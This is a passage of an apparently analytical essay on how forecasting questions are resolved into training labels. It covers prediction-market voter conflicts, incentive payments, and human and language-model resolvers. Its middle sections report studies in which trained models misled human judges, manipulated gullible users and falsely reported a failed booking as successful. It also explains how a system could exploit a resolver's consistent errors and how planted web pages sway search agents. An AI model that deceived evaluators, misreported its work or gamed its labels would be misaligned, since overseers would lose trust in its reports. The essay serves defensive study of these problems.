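UMA does not stop people from voting on questions they have bet on. In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of Polymarket's data and the public record of UMA's votes over the preceding year. The newspaper linked at least 60 per cent of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the question. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

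These figures show that voters had the opportunity to manipulate results, but not that they did so. The 60 per cent is a minimum, since a voter can also bet from an account that nobody can trace, but a voter with an account may have no bet on the question under vote. The one-in-five figure includes disputes in which the stake was tiny or the vote made no difference. A better test would compare how voters with and without bets voted on the same question, and count how often the bettors' votes changed the result. A wallet also does not always represent one person. One person can own several wallets, and the service UMA.rocks, which cast 8 per cent of the votes in recent disputes, pools the tokens of many holders and votes through a committee.

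James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told The Wall Street Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a few traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. Polymarket's spokeswoman said that only 0.2 per cent of its contracts go to a vote. This is reassuring for an AI developer who trains on a random sample of Polymarket questions, because even if every vote went wrong, only about two labels in a thousand would be false. It is less reassuring if the sample favours contentious questions or the system can influence which questions it gets.

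A UMA.rocks committee member known as Scout acknowledged that he regularly bet on disputed contracts while voting on them, and he defended the practice. UMA.rocks dismissed him in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies. He argued that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while those with money at risk look for the best answer. He has a point about effort, but a voter's incentive depends on when he bets. A voter who studies the evidence first and then bets on the label it supports gains from a correct ruling, while someone who bet before the dispute gains if his side wins, so he is likely to look for arguments for it.

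Large holders can also influence others' votes. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes a case from March 2025 in which one actor used 25 per cent of the voting power to settle a seven-million-dollar contract in a questionable way. The penalty for voting with the minority gives smaller holders a reason to follow a large one, even one without a majority. XTB's *Deväť krypto veľrýb ovláda sporné stávky na Polymarkete za miliardy dolárov*, a Slovak summary of another analysis, reports that nine wallets supplied about half of the tokens voted over three years, and that they almost always voted alike and won. This could mean that the nine controlled the results or that they usually judged correctly.

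Reform has been slow. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements. Eigen Labs, which was supposed to help change the system, has paused its work, according to XTB. In June the Strategy dispute still went to a token vote. An even larger market was in dispute that month over whether an interim agreement counted as permanent peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). UMA's description of its voting procedure still includes no rule against voting on a question when the voter has a stake in the outcome.

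### What it costs to outbid a stake

If some resolvers have a stake, a developer could try to pay them enough to make honesty worthwhile. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) work out how large the payment must be. They call the resolvers arbiters and assume that each votes once without seeing the others' votes.

They first reduce the effect of a single vote. In an ordinary market, a share in yes pays a dollar or nothing, so one vote can sometimes decide the full dollar. In their market, the share pays a dollar times the fraction of arbiters who vote yes. With $m$ arbiters, changing one vote moves each share's value by $1/m$ dollars, so an arbiter who holds $n$ shares gains $n/m$ dollars by lying.

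To counter this gain, the scheme pairs each arbiter with a randomly chosen fellow arbiter and pays her only if their votes match. Let $\mu_1$ be the probability that her colleague found yes given that she found yes, $\mu_0$ the same probability given that she found no, and $c$ the midpoint between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. A match on yes pays $k(1-c)$ and a match on no pays $kc$, where $k$ sets the overall level of pay.

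Now suppose an arbiter finds that the answer is no but owns shares in yes. If her colleague is honest, voting no earns her $(1-\mu_0)kc$ on average, and voting yes earns $\mu_0 k(1-c)$. By lying she therefore gives up

$$(1-\mu_0)kc-\mu_0 k(1-c)=k(c-\mu_0)=\frac{k\delta}{2},\qquad \delta=\mu_1-\mu_0.$$

Honesty pays at least as well as lying if this loss is no smaller than the gain of $n/m$, which means

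$$k\ge\frac{2n}{m\delta}.$$

The quantity $\delta$ measures how closely the arbiters' findings agree. Freeman and colleagues give the example of whether the Cleveland Cavaliers will win the 2016 basketball playoffs. Anyone who looks up the result can be almost certain that others will find the same, so $\delta$ is close to 1. For a question such as whether a presidential candidate will lie in a debate, $\delta$ is lower because people disagree about what counts as a lie.

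Suppose there are ten arbiters, and one of them holds 1,000 shares and can gain 100 dollars by lying. If $\delta$ is 0.9, for instance because $\mu_1 = 0.95$ and $\mu_0 = 0.05$, then $k$ has to be about 222 dollars. A match pays $k/2$, or 111 dollars, so she expects about 106 dollars in match payments if she votes honestly and 6 dollars if she lies. This difference exactly offsets her gain from lying. For a vague question with $\delta = 0.3$, the same stake requires a $k$ of 667 dollars.

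| Agreement $\delta$ | Arbiters $m$ | Gain from one false vote (dollars) | Required $k$ (dollars) | Upper limit on total pay, $mk$ (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 222 | 2,222 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 22 | 2,222 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 100 | 667 | 6,667 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 67 | 6,667 |

Adding arbiters doesn't reduce their total pay. With ten times as many arbiters, each vote moves the payout a tenth as far, so each arbiter needs a tenth of the pay, but there are ten times as many to pay. The upper limit on the total, $mk = 2n/\delta$, doesn't depend on $m$. Clearer criteria do lower the total, because they raise $\delta$.

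The limit overstates the expected cost, since no arbiter receives the full $k$. When $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ lie equally far from one half, as in the example, the expected total is about 1,060 dollars at $\delta = 0.9$ and 2,170 at $\delta = 0.3$. Both exceed 1,000 dollars, the most the shares could pay. For an AI developer, $n$ is whatever a resolver would gain if the label changed from no to yes, such as a bonus tied to the system's score. A prediction market can cover the expected total with trading fees from thousands of people, but a developer would have to pay it directly and would usually spend less by finding a resolver without such a bonus.

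The scheme has an advantage over UMA's penalties when the true answer is surprising. Suppose an arbiter found yes but expects only 40 per cent of her colleagues to have found it too. A flat reward for matching would lead her to vote no. If $\mu_0$ is 0.1, then $c$ is 0.25, and a match on yes pays three times as much as a match on no. She now earns $0.30k$ on average by voting yes and $0.15k$ by voting no, so she does better to report what she found.

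### Where the payments stop working

The required pay rises in proportion to the stake, so the scheme must limit how much any arbiter can bet. Otherwise someone who expected to vote could buy shares until lying was profitable at any given $k$. Freeman and colleagues propose assigning arbiters only after the market closes, so that nobody can buy into a market planning to judge it. Even for a perfectly clear question, their worst case requires a trading fee of 4 to 5 per cent when one arbiter may account for a thousandth of the money in the market.

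The proof also assumes that all the other arbiters are honest. If everyone votes yes without looking at the evidence, every vote matches. Each arbiter would then receive 111 dollars instead of an expected 106 in the example with $\delta = 0.9$, and 333 dollars instead of 217 with $\delta = 0.3$. Arbiters therefore gain most from skipping the work on vague questions, where careful work matters most.

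Collusion is more damaging. Suppose five of the ten arbiters each hold 1,000 shares and agree to vote "yes" whatever they find. When $\delta$ is 0.9, a member whose own finding was "no" gains about 480 dollars on her shares, because all five votes move together. Her expected payment for matching falls by only about 53 dollars, because her randomly chosen colleague is often in the group too. The 222-dollar level that deters a single liar is therefore too low to deter this group.

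The result does not carry over directly to rewards based on a yes-or-no label, because one vote may decide the whole label. A developer could instead use the fraction of yes votes as the label. The Brier loss still works with a fractional label such as 0.7, and the system's best answer is the expected fraction. But this trains the system to predict how the panel will divide, which for a vague question is quite different from predicting the event.

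The payments also don't protect against persuasion. An arbiter convinced by a false argument votes sincerely, and if the same argument convinces her colleagues, their votes match and they all get paid. Since $\delta$ measures agreement and not accuracy, the question would even look clearer than before.

### When the answer persuades the resolver

Current language models are very good at changing people's minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. AI systems moved the ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional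 canvassers did. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across the groups, the average number of checkable claims per conversation predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with how strongly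 they felt that the other side had made things up.

For a developer, this supports limiting the system's answer to a probability or a few sentences if resolvers will see it. A limit alone is not enough, because the restricted AI system still matched the coached debaters, who moved ratings by almost ten points. A long gap between reading the answer and deciding the label also helps. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A resolver who decides the label nine months after reading an answer may have forgotten most of the argument.

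The experiments cannot give a value for $a$ or $b$. There is no correct policy opinion or donation, so the experiments measured how far people moved but not whether they moved towards an error. A resolver who can look up whether a minister resigned may be much harder to sway than someone asked for an opinion on tax.

### Does training teach a system to mislead its judges?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that did have correct answers to compare with. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people approve of. To avoid asking people about every answer, the trainer usually relies on a *reward model*, a second model that imitates human judgements. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to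 write programs. People then judged whether the output was correct, with three minutes for each question or ten for each program.

For programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The rate at which people accepted wrong programs, which corresponds to $a$, rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. On the reading questions, the rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another, even though the judges earned three dollars for a correct verdict and half that for a wrong one.

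Later work undermines the conclusion that ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for the reading questions and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only score whether an argument sounded convincing. They repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model, giving the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50.

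Wen, Zhong and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate and reflected how people judge long documents in practice. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions it. Chandna's team did not repeat the study with human judges and fixed only one of the three training setups. The measurements of human error may therefore be accurate for the models in the original study, but they are weak evidence about RLHF in general.

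A resolver who reads the system's argument but not the evidence source is in the same position as the reward model in the flawed setup. He can reward only what sounds right, so a system trained on his labels gains little from being correct. The repeated experiment suggests that training can favour correct answers when the judge has the evidence, but it gave the passage to both models at once, so it cannot separate the effect of giving it to the judge from the effect of giving it to the other model.

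Averages can also hide influence that works on only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a language model learned from the approval of users simulated by other language models. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users were gullible and approved when the model encouraged harmful habits. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage their harmful habits, while treating everyone else properly. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some cases but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

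Therapy conversations, like policy opinions, have no correct answer to check against, but another task in Williams and colleagues' study did. The model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded because they couldn't see the error. Simulated users don't reliably show how common such weaknesses are in real people. The experiment shows only that training can find a small group of susceptible users if one exists and the model can recognise it. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Williams study, note that training on user feedback has since produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems too.

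Suppose 2 per cent of a developer's resolvers are persuadable, and the system raises their rate of false yes labels from 5 to 95 per cent. The average $a$ across all resolvers rises only from 0.05 to 0.068, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Breaking the labels down by resolver would immediately reveal the change.

### Appointing resolvers

The simplest rule is that nobody should decide a label they stand to gain from. This excludes bettors, employees whose bonuses depend on the system's score, and managers whose product launches are waiting for that score. Scout's objection that people with nothing at stake may not look carefully still needs an answer. A developer can encourage effort without giving anyone a preferred label by mixing in some questions whose answers it already knows and paying resolvers according to their accuracy on those.

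The developer should assign resolvers at random once the system's answers are final, and keep the assignment secret until the label is fixed. Suppose someone has bribed five people in a pool of 50. If the developer draws three at random and the majority decides, the chance that at least two of them were bribed is 2.3 per cent. If everyone knew the three names in advance, bribing two people would be enough. Random assignment does not protect the evidence source, which the criteria name openly, and the system can still persuade the resolvers through its answer unless the developer withholds it from them.

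Several resolvers are better than one only while their errors are independent. If each of three resolvers wrongly says yes 5 per cent of the time, the majority does so only 0.7 per cent of the time. But if all three read a persuasive answer that raises each one's error rate to 70 per cent, the majority is wrong 78 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single resolver. Resolvers should therefore work separately, look up the evidence for themselves, and not discuss the case before voting. UMA's voters do discuss cases in their chatroom before they vote.

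Each resolver should also write a reason that names the evidence and the part of the criteria it satisfies. A reason that only repeats the system's answer is worthless. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, one judge approved a wrong answer supported by invented figures and explained that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". If the rules had required a quotation from the passage, the judge would have had to look for the figures there. Nobody has tested whether written reasons make resolvers more accurate, but they at least let a second person check a label without starting again.

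These precautions take time. At FutureWorld's rate of about 320 labels a day, giving every question to three people for ten minutes each would take 160 hours, or a full day's work for 20 people. A developer can save most of this time by using one resolver for routine questions and three for questions that have vague terms, depend on a single source or attract large bets.

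## Language models as resolvers

Developers have an obvious reason to use language models as resolvers, since having three people check every FutureWorld label would take 160 hours of work a day. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that UMA's own automatic resolver costs about half a cent per question, while a disputed question takes UMA's voters two to four days. A model also has no bets to protect, and nobody can pay or threaten it. But it can repeat one mistake on thousands of questions, and a rewarded system can learn to exploit that mistake.

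### From data feeds to human appeal

The simplest automatic resolver is a program that reads one figure from one source, as FutureWorld's lookup programs do. Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchain programs, provides asset prices and sports scores in this way. Arguments can't change such a program's answer, but it can't resolve whether a government has "recognised" a rebel authority, and it repeats its source's errors and delays. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a market on when the US government shutdown of 2025 would end, which was resolved using the website of the Office of Personnel Management. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so people who had bet on the 12th lost.

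A language model with a search tool can handle questions that have no such feed. Chainlink Labs tested one on 1,660 resolved Polymarket questions, and Kota reports that it was right on 89.3 per cent of them, including 99.7 per cent of sports questions and 84.3 per cent of political ones. Every question had attracted more than $100,000 in trading, so there was plenty of reporting to find, and the model may have remembered some outcomes from its training. Wen and colleagues tested models as resolvers of disputed questions.

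Developers can also combine several models and use another to break ties, or have people decide appeals and the cases where the models' answers are uncertain. Human review works better if the model can return "can't tell" as an answer. UMA's resolver, for example, can answer "Too Early" when it lacks evidence.

### Four errors in a hundred labels

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch used language models to write, answer and resolve a large set of questions. Agents (models that search the web and choose their own next steps) drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents rated each draft for quality, for clarity and for whether an agent could resolve it later. The researchers kept only drafts with the top rating on all three, and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions. All had deadlines between 15 October and 31 December 2025, and the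 resolvers looked up the outcomes in mid-January.

Three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, two with identical instructions and one with different ones. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth answer. Where two of the Gemini agents agreed, the Opus answer matched theirs about three-quarters of the time. The final labels were 436 yes, 1,058 no and 5 void.

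An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors: one false yes, one false no, and two questions that the system should have voided. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. The estimate is above the observed 4 per cent because they treat every error rate as equally likely before the check, which gives $(4+1)/(100+2)$.

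The expert voided three questions in all, so the same method gives an estimate of 3.9 per cent for the share needing annulment. Metaculus has annulled about 8 per cent of its questions, and Bosse and colleagues conclude that their questions match or exceed the quality of human-written ones. The evidence that they exceed it is weak, because the interval for their rate runs from 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, which includes the Metaculus rate. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions also judged 8 per cent of them ambiguous or otherwise flawed. For two of the three voided questions, the source named in the criteria never published the required figure. A stricter check during drafting might have caught this.

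All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions. For anyone training a system, the most important finding is that Gemini tended to accept search snippets, the short summaries under each search result, without checking whether the source counted under the criteria. One question asked whether the US transport department would list any new road-safety grants on its website during a certain period. Gemini looked at the current page, found a "last updated" date within the period and gave a label. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page.

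Another question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Gemini found no search results reporting this, so it wrongly answered no. The tiebreaker runs only when the Gemini agents disagree, so it offers little protection against a habit they share.

### Why a consistent habit is worth more than random error

Suppose every question has a true probability of 0.6, and for 5 per cent of them the answer is in a database that the resolver can't search. On those questions it always says no. Since 60 per cent of these events do happen, 3 per cent of all labels are wrong. A system that recognises the database questions can answer 0 on them and lose nothing, whereas an honest answer of 0.6 loses 0.36 each time. Averaged over all questions, the trick saves

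$$0.05 \times 0.36 = 0.018.$$

Suppose instead that the resolver gets a random 3 per cent of labels wrong, in either direction. The probability of a yes label is then $0.03 + 0.94 \times 0.6 = 0.594$. A system that answers 0.594 instead of 0.6 lowers its expected squared error by $0.006^2$, or 0.000036. The two resolvers are equally accurate, but the system gains 500 times as much from the consistent habit.

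The habit is also easier to learn because every label in the group is the same, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. The system can learn that questions about official lists and registers nearly always resolve no without influencing the resolver or even seeing it. If it can also affect which questions are asked, it gains when more of these are asked.

### Do several models correct one another?

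An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes. Kota tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions whose markets had closed since May 2025. For each question, three models from different companies received the same search results, up to ten in total. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables.

Individually, the models answered 81.2 to 82.4 per cent of questions correctly. When they voted independently, with votes weighted by confidence, they got 83.43 per cent right, about 12 more questions than the best single model. Their errors were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 per cent of the time. If the errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right on about 91 per cent of questions.

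Many shared errors came from missing evidence. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level by the end of 2025. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered no because nothing confirmed the rise. They had to choose yes or no, so they could not report that the evidence was missing. Kota suggests letting resolvers abstain. Gemini's error on the sanctions list was also a wrong no. If resolvers commonly treat missing evidence as a no, a system trained on their labels will learn to underestimate the probability of events that get little coverage.

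### Deliberation and the resolver that reads an argument

Kota also let the models deliberate. Each answered alone, read the others' reasoning without knowing which model had written it, and could then change its answer. Accuracy was about 76 per cent, below that of any single model. Kota attributes this to confident but wrong models persuading correct ones to change their answers.

The study's figures hardly support this. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed after the models read one another's reasoning. Of these, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. The gap already existed before any discussion. In the deliberation run, the models agreed from the start on 1,002 questions and were wrong on 198 of them, compared with 114 wrong out of 978 unanimous answers in the independent run. Those 84 extra errors are enough to explain the whole difference between deliberation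 and a simple majority vote. The opening round was supposed to work the same way in both runs, so something else must have differed, perhaps the prompts.

The 88 changes were about as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so reading other models' reasoning did not improve accuracy. Those models were not rewarded for persuading anyone, but a forecasting system is if its argument reaches the resolver. A developer who lets the resolver read that argument would therefore be accepting a risk of manipulation for a benefit that did not appear even among models without that incentive. The experiment did not test a model trained to persuade, so it can't show how large the risk is.

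### Sending doubtful cases to people

Disagreement between models is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, even if combining their votes adds little. In the independent run, Kota's three models were right 88.34 per cent of the time when they all agreed and 57.82 per cent when they split. Their confidence also helped identify correct answers, but only when they agreed. The last column below applies Bosse and colleagues' figure of 13 minutes to the questions left for people.

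| Labels accepted from the models | Share of questions | Accuracy of those labels | Questions left for people | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every majority answer | 100% | 82.93% | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimous answers | 82.3% | 88.34% | 211 | 46 |
| Unanimous answers with high confidence | 47.4% | 97.87% | 626 | 136 |

Resolving every question by hand would take about 258 hours, so the strictest rule saves nearly half the work. Kota set the confidence threshold at the median for the same 1,189 questions used to test it, so accuracy will probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

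Dropping the other 626 questions would avoid the work of resolving them but bias the set towards clear, well-reported outcomes. If people resolve them instead, they may do better without seeing the models' explanations. Kota cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

### How far an answer's form can sway a model

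*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often irrelevant features reverse a model's correct judgements. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had ranked and gave the worse answer an irrelevant advantage, such as greater length, a more confident tone or a claim that most people preferred it. Across 18 judges, most of them models from 2025 or earlier, this reversed between 10.2 and 42.4 per cent of correct judgements, depending on the judge.

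The lower figure is too high an estimate of the effect, because some judgements change whenever the wording does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge with the lowest rate, switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

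A judge's accuracy on unaltered answers is a poor guide to how well it resists such changes. Two of the judges were right on about 83 per cent of the unaltered pairs, but the changes reversed 11.4 per cent of one's correct judgements and 23.3 per cent of the other's. Developers therefore need to test a resolver on altered answers as well as ordinary ones. General-purpose models did better than most models trained specifically to judge by writing out a verdict. Zhou and colleagues report that training judges on pairs in which the worse answer has the irrelevant advantage reduced the problem, with little loss of general ability. If the resolver only has to look up what happened, a simpler remedy is not to show it any answer.

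### Planted and misapplied web evidence

Misleading web pages could influence a resolver that searches the web, even if it never sees the system's answer. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed misleading pages among the search results of 13 models that were answering questions about products and services. On average, the models' final answers recommended what the planted pages promoted 13.4 per cent of the time. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

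Adding apparently separate sources made a difference, but repeating one source did not. A single page with false signs of authority succeeded in 14.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 24.8 per cent for several pages that seemed to agree independently. As with Fabian's missile report, the resolver has to check where each source got its information.

The experimenters gave the planted pages to the model directly, so these figures don't account for the difficulty of getting a page into real search results. Recommending a product also differs from deciding whether an event happened, so the rates can't be used as values of $a$ or $b$.

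Instructions to examine and cross-check sources lowered the rate, but not to zero. Asking the same model to review its work is a poor safeguard, since the models rated their own misled answers 0.31 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than an outside auditor did. Resistance can also lead to wrong rejections. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine piece of software in eight of ten cases with no planted evidence. A resolver that treats every source as unreliable would void many questions or, if it cannot void them, record too many as no.

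True evidence can still mislead a language model. When *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. Forecasting questions often come in such near-identical versions, like the Strategy contracts for 31 May, 30 June and 31 December. Ordinary search results can also shift a verdict. In *SafeSearch* (2025), a model became more inclined to say yes to risky medical treatments once it could search, often because it had found unreliable pages such as personal blogs.

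Criteria that name a source prevent much of this, because the resolver can open that source directly instead of relying on search results. For other questions, the developer can require the resolver to quote the passage that settles the question and state which event, date and threshold the passage refers to. A second model can then compare these details with the criteria. No study cited here tested this procedure on forecasting questions.

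### Fixing the judge in advance

Polymarket's note on the Strategy market changed the apparent rules after people had bet. In the a16z crypto article, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who advises technology companies and blockchain projects, proposes a way to prevent this. Whoever creates a question would specify the exact version of the model that will resolve it, the prompt, and the sources the model may use. A blockchain would store these choices so that traders could inspect them before betting and nobody could alter them later.

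This would rule out a late reinterpretation by the platform, and there would be no voters to bribe, but someone could still tamper with the sources. The same article describes a market on territorial control in Ukraine that depended on an online map. Somebody allegedly edited the map to change the result, and a fixed model would have read the edited version.

Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for them: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." That may be enough for a fair bet, since both sides know the rules, but it is a poor standard for a training signal. A trader who allows for the judge's mistakes is forecasting the judge's ruling, and a system trained on the judge's labels will do the same. Earlier in the article, Hall complains that bad resolution makes prices reflect a mixture of the event's probability and guesses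 about the ruling. A predictable judge makes those guesses more accurate but doesn't remove them from the price.

The longer the judge stays fixed, the more labels the system has for learning the judge's habits. If the judge also reads the system's answers, anyone with the same model and prompt can test arguments privately and submit the most effective one.

A developer can keep most of the benefit by fixing a pool of judges and the rule for choosing among them, then drawing one at random for each question after the answers are final. Suppose one of the four models in the pool always answers no to database questions and the other three answer correctly. If the true probability is 0.6, the chance of a yes label is $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$, and a system that answers 0.45 instead of 0.6 lowers its expected squared error by $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ per database question. If the bad judge resolved every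 question, the reduction would be 0.36. Using that judge a quarter of the time therefore shrinks the gain to a sixteenth. This assumes that the other three models don't share the habit, but Kota's correlations suggest that they often would.

### Evidence Markets

Some questions, such as which of two language models is better at a certain task, have no external outcome for a resolver to look up. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade et al., 2026) proposes a market that resolves such questions from evidence its traders submit. For a comparison of models, each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer. A language model decides whether to admit each piece and gives its reasons. It should reject anything irrelevant, wrong or repetitive.

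Anyone who thinks the judge has made a mistake can offer to stake money on a challenge. The highest bidder wins the right to challenge and writes a counter-argument. The same judge reads the evidence, its earlier reasons and the counter-argument, and decides again. The challenger gets the stake back with a small reward if the challenge succeeds, and loses it otherwise.

A challenger who has bet on the result can have reason to challenge even without good grounds. Hossain and colleagues overlook this when they argue that the expected loss of a stake will deter groundless challenges. If she stakes $1,000 and would gain $10,000 on her shares if the judge reversed its decision, the challenge is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 9 per cent, whether or not she is right. The judge also receives only her argument before deciding again, which gives a persuasive writer an advantage.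 Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure. A different model or a person could review the challenge instead, and the other side could be allowed to reply.

The market has an unusual way of limiting the influence of any one trader. Once it has collected $K$ pieces of evidence, it calculates the share $\theta_i$ that supports each outcome $i$ and draws the result at random, with probability

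$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\theta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau$ controls how random the draw is. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds $m$ pieces and withholds some of them can shift the probabilities by at most $m/(\tau K)$ in total. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly, the other answers 30, and one trader supplied ten of the questions. With $\tau = 1$, the trader could have moved either model's probability by at most five percentage points by withholding evidence, but the better model is drawn only 60 per cent of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, it is drawn 98 per cent of the time, but the limit rises to 50 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

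An AI developer who used the draw as a label would therefore have to choose between noisy labels and weak protection. Using the shares $\theta_i$ as the values to predict would remove the noise but not the influence. The proof covers withheld evidence but not fabricated evidence, which only the judge can stop. The work is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested the judge against traders with real money at stake.

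### When the resolver and the system are the same model

In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster, with a Brier loss of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. This raises a possible concern about favouritism, which researchers have studied in models that grade written answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the answers deserved, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. Older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *UDA* (2025), judges' preference for their own answers ranged from −38 to +90 per cent across judges on one set of questions. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of this bias among newer leading models.

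Hiding the system's forecast from the resolver prevents this kind of favouritism but not shared errors. If both copies misunderstand "launch" in the same way, the forecast and the label will match even though neither copy has seen the other's work. Training then reinforces the misunderstanding, because the label appears to confirm it.

Even a few shared errors could affect a close comparison. The expert found that about 2 per cent of the labels in Bosse and colleagues' sample had yes and no reversed. If Gemini had given the wrongly recorded outcome a probability of 0.8 on such questions and GPT-5 had given it 0.2, Gemini would lose 0.04 per question and GPT-5 would lose 0.64. Averaged across all questions, this would put Gemini ahead by 0.012, most of the actual gap of 0.015. This is an extreme case, and nothing in the study shows that it happened. Both forecasters also worked from research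 that GPT-5 had gathered in October, long before the resolvers searched for the outcomes.

The danger is greater if the developer updates the resolver along with the system. Each change in how the system interprets a question then changes the labels, so the two can drift together while the score improves. Keeping the resolver fixed during a training run prevents this, but it also gives the system a stable set of resolver tendencies to learn.

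A resolver from another company is safer, but it can still be wrong on the same questions. In Kota's results, when the OpenAI model was wrong, DeepSeek and Llama were each wrong about 64 per cent of the time, although all three had read the same search results, which probably increased the overlap. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, so a resolver from another company may not be independent. A developer can measure the problem by having two resolvers, one from the system's own company and one from another, label the same questions, and then scoring the system against each set of labels. If the system scores clearly better against the labels from its own company's resolver, people should resolve the questions on which the two sets differ.

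## Hiding answers from resolvers and auditing the labels

A system can't persuade a resolver who never reads its answer, and hiding the answer takes almost no effort. The developer stores the answer, gives the resolver only the question and the criteria, and lets a simple program compute the score once the label is final. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) states the strict requirement that nothing the system writes may influence how anyone produces the label, though they may study the question freely.

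A careless review process can undo this. Take the earlier example, where the event has a probability of 0.6 and the resolver errs 5 per cent of the time in each direction. The system forecasts that yes is more likely, and a manager has only the labels that contradict the forecast rechecked. The recheck corrects every false no but leaves every false yes, so the share of yes labels rises from 59 to 62 per cent, even though no resolver has seen a forecast. Reviewers should choose which labels to recheck at random.

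Blinding fails if the AI's answer reaches the resolver indirectly, through a newspaper, a market price or an altered evidence source. The developer can prevent this by publishing nothing until the label is final. This works for a benchmark, but most people want a forecast before the event.

### Erasing a few answers unread

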